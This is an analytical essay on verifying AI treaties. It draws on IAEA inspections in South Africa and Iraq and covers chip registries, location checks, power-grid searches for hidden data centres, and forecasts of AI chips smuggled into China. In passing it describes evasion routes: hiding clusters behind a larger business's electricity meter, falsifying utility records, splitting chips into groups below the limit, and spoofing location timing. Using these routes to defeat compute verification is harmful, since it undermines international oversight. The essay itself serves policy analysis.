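
### South Africa's uranium

The IAEA had to check a declared stock of nuclear material in South Africa, which had enriched uranium for years without full inspection. The country accepted inspections of all its nuclear material in September 1991, and the agency's members asked for a check that its declaration was complete. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) describes how a team did this between December 1991 and August 1992.

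The team began with a material balance for the plant that had made highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, but the amounts of uranium going in and coming out did not match. Much of the uranium had left the plant as depleted waste, which managers had measured carelessly because it was worth little. The team then turned to the plant's operating records, which covered its feed and product, the equipment in service and, from 1980, its electricity use. The records agreed with each other and with the declared output.

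One inspector reconstructed 15 years of the South African plant's history and calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. He said in an interview for PNNL that he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own, so it did not influence his estimate. Agencies from several countries, including the FBI, also dated samples of the records to check for forgery. The inspectors were lucky to have the records, since the rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years. A chip treaty could require owners to keep purchase, power and repair records from the day it was signed.

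In September 1992 the team reported "no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. In March 1993 South Africa admitted that it had built nuclear weapons. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes that there were seven devices, all dismantled in secret by 1991. South Africa had melted down the uranium from the weapons and included it in the declaration. The inventory was therefore sound, but South Africa had concealed what the uranium had been used for.

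In 1992 the team had visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and seen a metal shed with a large concrete ramp. Officials told them that the air force used it as a store and workshop, and the team found no evidence of nuclear testing. After the admission, inspectors returned and watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and barrels of concrete. South Africa had never carried out a test there, so the 1992 finding was accurate, but the team had missed the preparations for one.

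The search might still have exposed the weapons programme eventually. One of the officials interviewed by PNNL said the agency would have had to raise the matter itself, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) reports that by September 1993 the agency had concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. It was still checking the output of low-enriched uranium, which is used in power stations, two years after the agreement, even though the country had offered inspectors access "anytime, anyplace".

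### The powers inspectors gained

Iraq offered no such cooperation. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material and found it in order, while scientists at the same complex secretly worked on enriching uranium. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the sweeping access that also let them account for Iraq's Scud missiles. Kelley describes the operation as quasi-military, with a large UN logistics team behind it. The Security Council could impose those terms because Iraq had just lost a war, so inspectors of AI chips could not expect the same access to a major power.

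The lasting change for other countries was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can add to their agreements with the IAEA. States that adopt it must report more of their nuclear work, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges. They also let inspectors collect environmental samples and visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice.

A power to inspect helps only if inspectors use it. The IAEA's older agreements already allowed "special inspections", which go beyond routine visits. Kelley writes that the agency has called for them only twice, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993, and has in effect given up the right. Demanding one amounts to accusing a government of cheating and can start a crisis. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which a government can describe as voluntary and can presumably refuse.

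### What AI proposals would require

Proposals for AI treaties rely more on tracking chips than on finding secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that inspectors can watch the supply chain because only a few companies make AI chips, whereas covert data centres may be hard to detect. It adds that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so even fairly small sites may need monitoring.

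In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and have inspectors approve and monitor runs above 10^22. To enforce these limits, each government would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100e, or with more memory than 16 H100s, into a declared site and to submit a register of the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of every chip in these clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that owners could not hide a chip by reporting it as scrap.

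Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the banned level. In 2025 it also cost around $500,000, more than nearly any hobbyist would spend. Other proposals have higher limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set theirs in operations per second. The comparison below takes the figures from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, and converts them at the H100's 16-bit rate:

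| Proposal | Training run banned above | Cluster banned above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | No limit set | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 operations | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 operations | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

Under the MIRI draft, groups of up to 16 H100e could stay outside declared sites if owners did not network them, pool them or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone buying enough of these chips to build a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few to remain outside clusters once governments have catalogued the clusters. That may be true where owners cooperate, but a smuggled stock of 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate for China, could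 be split into about 41,000 groups of 16.

The draft also considers declaring clusters in stages. Governments would declare those above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. This would give intelligence agencies time to improve their searches, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give states more time to hide chips.

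### A limit smaller than the error

Estimates of undeclared chips are far too rough to test limits like these. Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled into China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a range about 130 times as wide as a limit of 10,000. The estimate would look the same whether a government declared all its chips or left out 10,000. To detect a missing 10,000 by the IAEA's standard for uranium and plutonium, a balance of the world's 20 million H100e would need a standard error of about 3,000, or 0.015%.

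Koopmanschap and Barten have the same difficulty with Epoch's ownership data. They expect that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further work on the data, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This is a hundred times the limit of 10,000.

A much smaller stock could still be used to break the rules. The draft treaty assumes that 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 operations. At that rate, 10,000 would need about 28 hours.

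The estimates can still show that a declaration is far too low. If a government declared 50,000 smuggled chips when the bottom of the interval was 290,000, inspectors would have good reason to demand an explanation, even after allowing for chips that had failed. If it declared 500,000, the estimate would be consistent with an honest declaration, but also with a million more hidden chips.

### Searching places that nobody declared

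Inspectors could look for undeclared sites by sampling buildings instead of entries on a list. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how many visits this would take in the United States. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, which is roughly as much as 20 households. On its own electricity meter it would stand out among ordinary businesses, so someone hiding it would want to put it behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips, and about 235,000 American sites are large enough.

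A run of 10^26 operations, completed within two years, would need about 131 such hiding places. The sampling formula then gives the number of visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) = about 5,300

That comes to about 2,650 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 carried out by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Larger projects are easier to catch because they need more sites. A smaller run of 10^25 operations, still ten times the MIRI limit, would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to find one of them.

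These figures assume that inspectors never miss chips at a site they visit. If they overlooked half of the hidden clusters they visited, they would need twice as many visits. Finding one cluster would prove that the declaration was incomplete and might yield records or witnesses, but it would not locate the others.

A data centre could realistically be disguised as an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that this would be easier than hiding one under water or underground, because equipment and staff could come and go unnoticed.

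Inspectors could use electricity records to decide where to look, but the records produce false alarms. Parshall tried a simple screen that flags a meter if its monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. With the load of a 16-chip site added to real records, the screen missed 17–26% of cases among businesses using up to five times as much power as the chips. It also flagged 17 of 804 meters with no added load. If that rate held for the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, the screen would send inspectors to about 20,000 innocent businesses. Parshall expects better methods to do much better.

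The calculation also depends on trustworthy electricity data, and Parshall limits it to governments searching their own territory. A state hiding chips could falsify its utility's records or run the site on its own generators.

### What finding nothing is worth

A search that finds nothing should make inspectors less suspicious, but how much less depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a state has a hidden stock above the limit, and d the chance that the search would find such a stock. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden stock falls to:

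p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p at 30% and d at 70%, this is 0.09 ÷ 0.79, or about 11%. Other inputs give:

| Chance before the search | Search would find it 30% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 9% |

A search that was unlikely to find hidden chips hardly changes the starting estimate when it finds none, so an inspectorate that visits few places can report finding nothing year after year without giving much reassurance.

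Repeating the search helps only if it can succeed where the last one failed. If a second year had an independent 70% chance of finding a hidden stock, finding nothing again would lower the 11% to about 4%. But if the 70% means that the methods always find ordinary buildings and never find halls inside mountains, a second year of the same methods would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 11%. Similarly, auditing South Africa's uranium was a good way to find missing uranium but a poor way to find weapons that no longer existed.

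False alarms weaken the evidence from a search, whether or not it raises an alarm. Suppose the starting chance of a hidden stock is 30%, a search detects a hidden stock 70% of the time, and a search of an honest state raises a false alarm 10% of the time. An alarm then raises the chance of a hidden stock to 75%, and no alarm lowers it to 12.5%. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, an alarm raises the chance to only 50%. If the starting chance is 5%, an alarm raises it to only 27%, even with a 10% false-alarm rate. Inspectors therefore need the right to visit the place that caused an alarm, or each alarm will lead to a dispute over how likely it is to be false. Under the MIRI draft, such "challenge inspections" need approval from a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council's proactive decisions require consensus, so if that rule covers inspections, either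 country could veto a visit to its own territory.

The starting chance also depends on the search. According to Parshall, a rational government cheats only if its chance of being caught is below:

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A government that valued a secret AI project at four times the penalty for being caught would go ahead unless the chance of detection reached 80%, so a search with a 70% chance of finding the project would not deter it. Inspectors who made fewer visits would therefore have to lower d, the chance of detection, and also raise p, their estimate of the probability that a secret project exists.

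### How long a project could stay hidden

Published estimates of how long a covert AI project would escape notice are hard to find. Parshall's two-year figure is a target for inspectors, based on the longest training run worth starting. If a run took longer, one started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall assumes that progress would be slow under a treaty, but at recent rates the same calculation gives about four and a half months.

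The detection rate gives a rough estimate of how long projects would stay hidden. If inspectors have a 70% chance of finding a project in any year, spread evenly over the year, they would find half of all projects within about seven months, and 9% would still be undetected after two years. At 30% a year, finding half would take almost two years. If the deadline were four and a half months, even inspectors with a 70% annual chance would find only about 36% of projects in time.

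South Africa started making highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and did not admit to its nuclear weapons until March 1993, although foreign governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s. A secret chip project might need only months to achieve its purpose, so inspectors would have less time to find it.

### Registries and location checks

A registry would record each chip's serial number at the factory and its owner after each sale. This would turn part of the completeness problem into a correctness problem. Every new chip would be in the registry, so if one were diverted, its listed owner could not show it to inspectors. Inspectors could then look for missing chips by sampling the registry, as they would a declaration.

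To keep the registry up to date, each seller would have to file a sales notice reporting the buyer and the serial numbers. Without these notices, the records would end at the first customer, as they did when Gigabyte traced a server in Shanghai back to a buyer in Malaysia.

Location checks would let inspectors follow chips between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

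The checks fail if someone moves the chip and leaves behind a device that answers for it. Tee and Happel designed their fingerprint test to prevent this, but the test makes the timing harder. It takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time could mask a move of more than 4,000 km, farther than from Singapore to Shanghai. They also warn that a smuggler might run the test faster than expected, for example by speeding up the chip, and use the time saved to hide a longer journey.

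All three measures work best on chips that have not yet been sold. If 660,000 H100e are already dispersed, smugglers divert another 300,000 in the next year, and 25% of both groups are discovered, 720,000 remain unknown. If a registry raises the discovery rate to 90% for the new chips only, 525,000 remain unknown. This would cut the number of unknown new chips by 87%, from 225,000 to 30,000, but the total by only 27%. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip entered a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the treaty began.

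For chips already in use, inspectors would have only the makers' old sales records, which have gaps. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips with security devices in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. They also point out that an owner could refuse to install new software. Dispersed chips would therefore enter the registry only if their owners declared them or inspectors found them by other means.

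## Forecasting covert stocks

Negotiating a treaty would take years, so its inspectors would need to know how many hidden chips there will be when it takes effect, as well as how many there are now. Export officials face a similar question when they decide whether to tighten a rule. Both can project an estimate of the present stock forward, but the forecast will include the errors in that estimate and add new ones about the future.

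### From one year to the next

The bookkeeping equation for a stock becomes a forecast once the analyst supplies next year's arrivals and retirements:

S(next) = S(now) × (1 − r) + A × g

Here r is the share of chips that owners retire in a year, A is the past year's arrivals, and g is a growth factor, the forecaster's guess at how much arrivals will change. Epoch AI's medians are 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025 and 480,000 in 2025 alone. If all 660,000 were still working at the start of 2026, the stock at the end of the year would be:

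| Arrivals in 2026 | 5% retired | 28% retired |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of 2025's | 675,000 | 523,000 |
| The same as 2025's | 1.11 million | 955,000 |
| Twice 2025's | 1.59 million | 1.44 million |

Over one year, the growth factor matters far more than the retirement rate. The lower retirement rate looks more realistic for China at the moment, because few owners will scrap old servers that sell for so much. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

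The forecaster must also carry forward the uncertainty in both S and A. Suppose arrivals in 2026 have the same median and interval as Epoch's figure for 2025, and owners retire 5% of the old stock. If a simulation draws the old stock and the new arrivals independently, the 90% interval for the end of 2026 is about 610,000 to 2.3 million H100e. But the two errors have a common cause. If investigators detect 10% of smuggling and the forecaster has assumed 25%, both figures are too low. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the interval widens to about 465,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

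### What moves the growth factor

Bans and licences have the best-documented effect on smuggling. Smuggling surged during the H20 ban, and Epoch AI reports that grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted it. Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling picked up again after China itself restricted H20 imports.

A licence reduces smuggling only if the legal chips reach buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes buyers who turned to smugglers because legal H200s were stuck at the border. The first legal deliveries came in August 2026. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

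Domestic supply is unlikely to remove the incentive to smuggle chips soon. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are nevertheless moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

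Enforcement probably lowers the growth factor. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow, although smugglers can change routes.

Prices respond to all of these pressures. A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) in China at the end of 2025. Its price had more than doubled by June, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by late November dealers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

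A price rise of this size could accompany either more smuggling or less. Suppose buyers cut their purchases by about 0.5% for every 1% rise in price. If demand had not changed, a fivefold increase in price would mean sales had fallen to about 45% of their old level. If demand had tripled over the same year, sales would have risen by about a third.

The hourly rent of a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents in China rose by almost 10% from mid-November, according to 方. The shortage is therefore specific to China, but rents do not show how much of it comes from weaker supply and how much from stronger demand.

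### The 2023 forecast and its score

In October 2023, CNAS estimated that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China if they tried. Epoch AI later estimated a median of 169,000 smuggled chips for 2024 (90% interval 66,000 to 440,000) and 280,000 for 2025 (110,000 to 751,000). The CNAS range overlaps the bottom of Epoch's 2024 interval but lies entirely below its 2025 interval.

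The simulations behind the forecast gave a much wider range, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, which includes Epoch's medians. CNAS calculated that the top of this range, which it described as the most optimistic case for smugglers, would be about 4% of all AI chips made in 2025. Epoch's median for 2025 is just under 5% of the computing power sold that year. The units differ, but smugglers seem to have done about as well as CNAS thought possible.

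CNAS correctly predicted that smuggling would grow. It expected larger smuggling operations because China would want more computing power, the gap between legal and banned chips would widen, and more controlled chips would be in circulation. But it assumed that the market for AI chips would grow by about 30% a year, whereas about half of all the computing power sold since 2022 was sold in 2025. It also could not have known about the H20 ban or the Blackwell chips.

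The condition "if they set out to" does not explain why the forecast was too low. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, the longer study behind the forecast, separates how many chips determined smugglers could obtain from whether they would try. A half-hearted effort should have yielded fewer chips than forecast, but the estimates are well above the forecast.

Whether the forecast looks accurate also depends on when it is checked. Epoch AI's earlier article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimated that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024, and the CNAS forecast would have looked correct against that figure. The estimate for 2024 has since changed and could change again. Epoch's figures also rely partly on a 2024 model by Grunewald and Fist, who worked on the original forecast, so the figures are not a fully independent test of it.

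### The forecast for 2026

Grunewald later forecast how much computing power China would acquire in 2026, leaving out chips rented abroad. His median was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to come from legal H200s, about 25% from Huawei's Chinese-made chips, and the rest from smuggled chips (about 20,000 B300-equivalents) and Huawei chips made illegally abroad through proxies.

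The table converts these figures at 2.5 H100e per B300 and compares them with what has come out since:

| Source of chips | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later figure (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 480,000 | About 40,000 by November |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 880,000, as Epoch AI projects for the year |
| Smuggled chips | 50,000 | No count yet |
| Huawei chips made abroad | 70,000 | No count yet |
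| Total | 800,000 | At least 920,000 |

The total may be close to the forecast even though the forecasts for its two largest parts were badly wrong in opposite directions. Grunewald's estimate of 40,000, made in November, is a twelfth of the number he had forecast.

He was right that the United States would allow the exports, but Beijing did not approve the imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, they would have cost $18 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were only $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so either most of the stockpile dates from earlier quarters or the count is too high. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments.

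The smuggling part of the forecast, 50,000 H100e, is about a tenth of Epoch's median for 2025. A fall that steep would fit the arrests and the high prices. But the forecast assumed that China would have plenty of legal H200s, and without them buyers had more reason to smuggle. The Chinese models that show signs of training on Blackwell chips needed 6,600 to 9,250 of them for their final training runs, which is a third to almost half of the 20,000 forecast for the whole year. However, companies could have rented those chips or smuggled them in during 2025.

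Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went up for sale after Washington restricted remote access in November. If even 2,000 of them were newly smuggled, they would equal a tenth of his figure. In the same fortnight, a dealer in Shenzhen said B300 servers had sold out, so the reports conflict on how many are available.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's total

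The smuggled share of the computing power inside China is:

share = U ÷ (U + L)

U is the smuggled stock, and L is the stock from legal imports and domestic production, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The last column of the table compares China's total with the 14.4 million H100e that the United States would hold if it had 72% of the 20 million sold since 2022.

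| Smuggled (H100e) | Total in China | Smuggled share | US stock ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 1.49 million | 19% | 9.7 |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 35% | 7.7 |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.8 million | 57% | 5.1 |

ChinaTalk's figures for L are slightly higher, at 460,000 H100e of legal imports and 904,000 of domestic chips. Using these figures lowers the three shares to 18%, 33% and 54%, so the result depends mostly on U.

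Some forecasts of Chinese AI progress hardly change across this range, including the forecast that Chinese companies will keep releasing models like Kimi K3. Moonshot needed at most about 3,000 Blackwells, or 7,500 H100e, for K3's final training run, which is under 3% of even the low estimate.

Forecasts about scale change much more. With more chips, China's laboratories can run more experiments at once and serve more users. The total is less useful for judging whether one company can match the largest American training runs, because smuggled chips are spread among many buyers.

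Forecasts of what enforcement would achieve are the most sensitive to the estimate of smuggling. Suppose Huawei makes 880,000 H100e in a year and smugglers bring in as much as they did in 2025. Stopping all smuggling would cut the combined supply by 18% if 2025 smuggling was at the bottom of Epoch's interval, 35% if it was at the median and 59% if it was at the top.

Published forecasts of the American lead often assume no smuggling. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power made in 2026 as China with no exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales. Another IFP analysis put the lead without exports or smuggling at 31 times. If smuggling increased China's supply by half, a lead of 31 times would shrink to about 21 times, and if it doubled China's supply, to about 15 times.

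The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Only about 1% of that number had arrived by November, so the American lead in 2026 is probably closer to the forecasts that assume no exports. Smuggling is one of the main reasons the lead could be smaller.

### Rented chips

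ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e of chips rented abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Including these chips at the median lowers the smuggled shares from 19%, 35% and 57% to 12%, 23% and 42%, respectively.

The amount of computing power that China rents is even less certain than the amount it smuggles. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 post, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, while Epoch's smuggling estimate has a range of only 1.3 million. Combined with the median smuggling estimate, the rental bounds put China's total between 2.5 million and almost 11 million.

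The effect of rented chips on a forecast also depends on what the chips can do. ChinaTalk argued that long-distance delays probably make them unsuitable for large training runs. A reader replied that distance should not matter much and that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader has the better argument about distance, because chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, and they can all be in one building in Malaysia.

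One company can also use both smuggled and rented chips. *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that a White House adviser said Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents saying that Moonshot rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, which Moonshot disputes. A forecast of Moonshot's next model that counted only smuggled chips, or only rented ones, could be far too low.

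The November 2026 rule could reverse part of this. If it cut off all 1.03 million H100e, China would lose more computing power than smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate. But some owners might sell chips they can no longer rent out. If a tenth of the 1.03 million H100e ended up in China, the smuggled total would rise by about 103,000 H100e, a fifth of the 2025 median. The rule may also produce better data, since it requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

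### What a forecaster should publish

A forecaster should publish the interval along with the median, and define exactly what the forecast covers. A forecast for "China" might or might not include the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which are almost as many as Epoch's median for all smuggled chips. The forecaster should also state how they convert between units, since Grunewald's figure of 320,000 becomes 800,000 in H100e.

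The assumed detection rate belongs next to the forecast interval. If a total was scaled up from known cases using a 25% rate, a reader who thinks 50% is more accurate can then halve it without rerunning the forecast.

The forecaster should also list the events that would change the forecast, with a rough size for each:

| Event | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Beijing admits the H200s in Hong Kong | Up to 600,000 H100e of legal chips, and less reason to smuggle |
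| Prosecutors expose another very large scheme | A higher estimate of past smuggling; the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median by 30% |
| Owners abroad sell a tenth of the chips that China rents | About 103,000 H100e more smuggled |
| Washington allows Blackwell sales, as Trump has suggested it may in two or three years | Less smuggling of Blackwells, and more of whatever remains banned |

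The total amount of smuggled compute may never be known, so the forecaster should also predict something that people will count. For example, if 25% of smuggled compute is eventually detected, a forecast of 480,000 H100e smuggled in 2026 implies that about 120,000 H100e will eventually appear in indictments and news reports. If 300,000 H100e appear by the end of 2029, either more was smuggled or a larger share was detected than the forecaster assumed.

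Random inspections would allow a more direct test. CNAS proposed checking about one in every 2,000 exported chips each year, and calculated that this would detect the loss of 10,000 chips out of a million within six months, with 90% confidence. The roughly 230 checks required would find only two or three chips missing on average, which is enough to detect a loss but too few to estimate its size. With ten times as many checks, inspectors would expect to find about 23 chips missing and could estimate the total to within about 40%.
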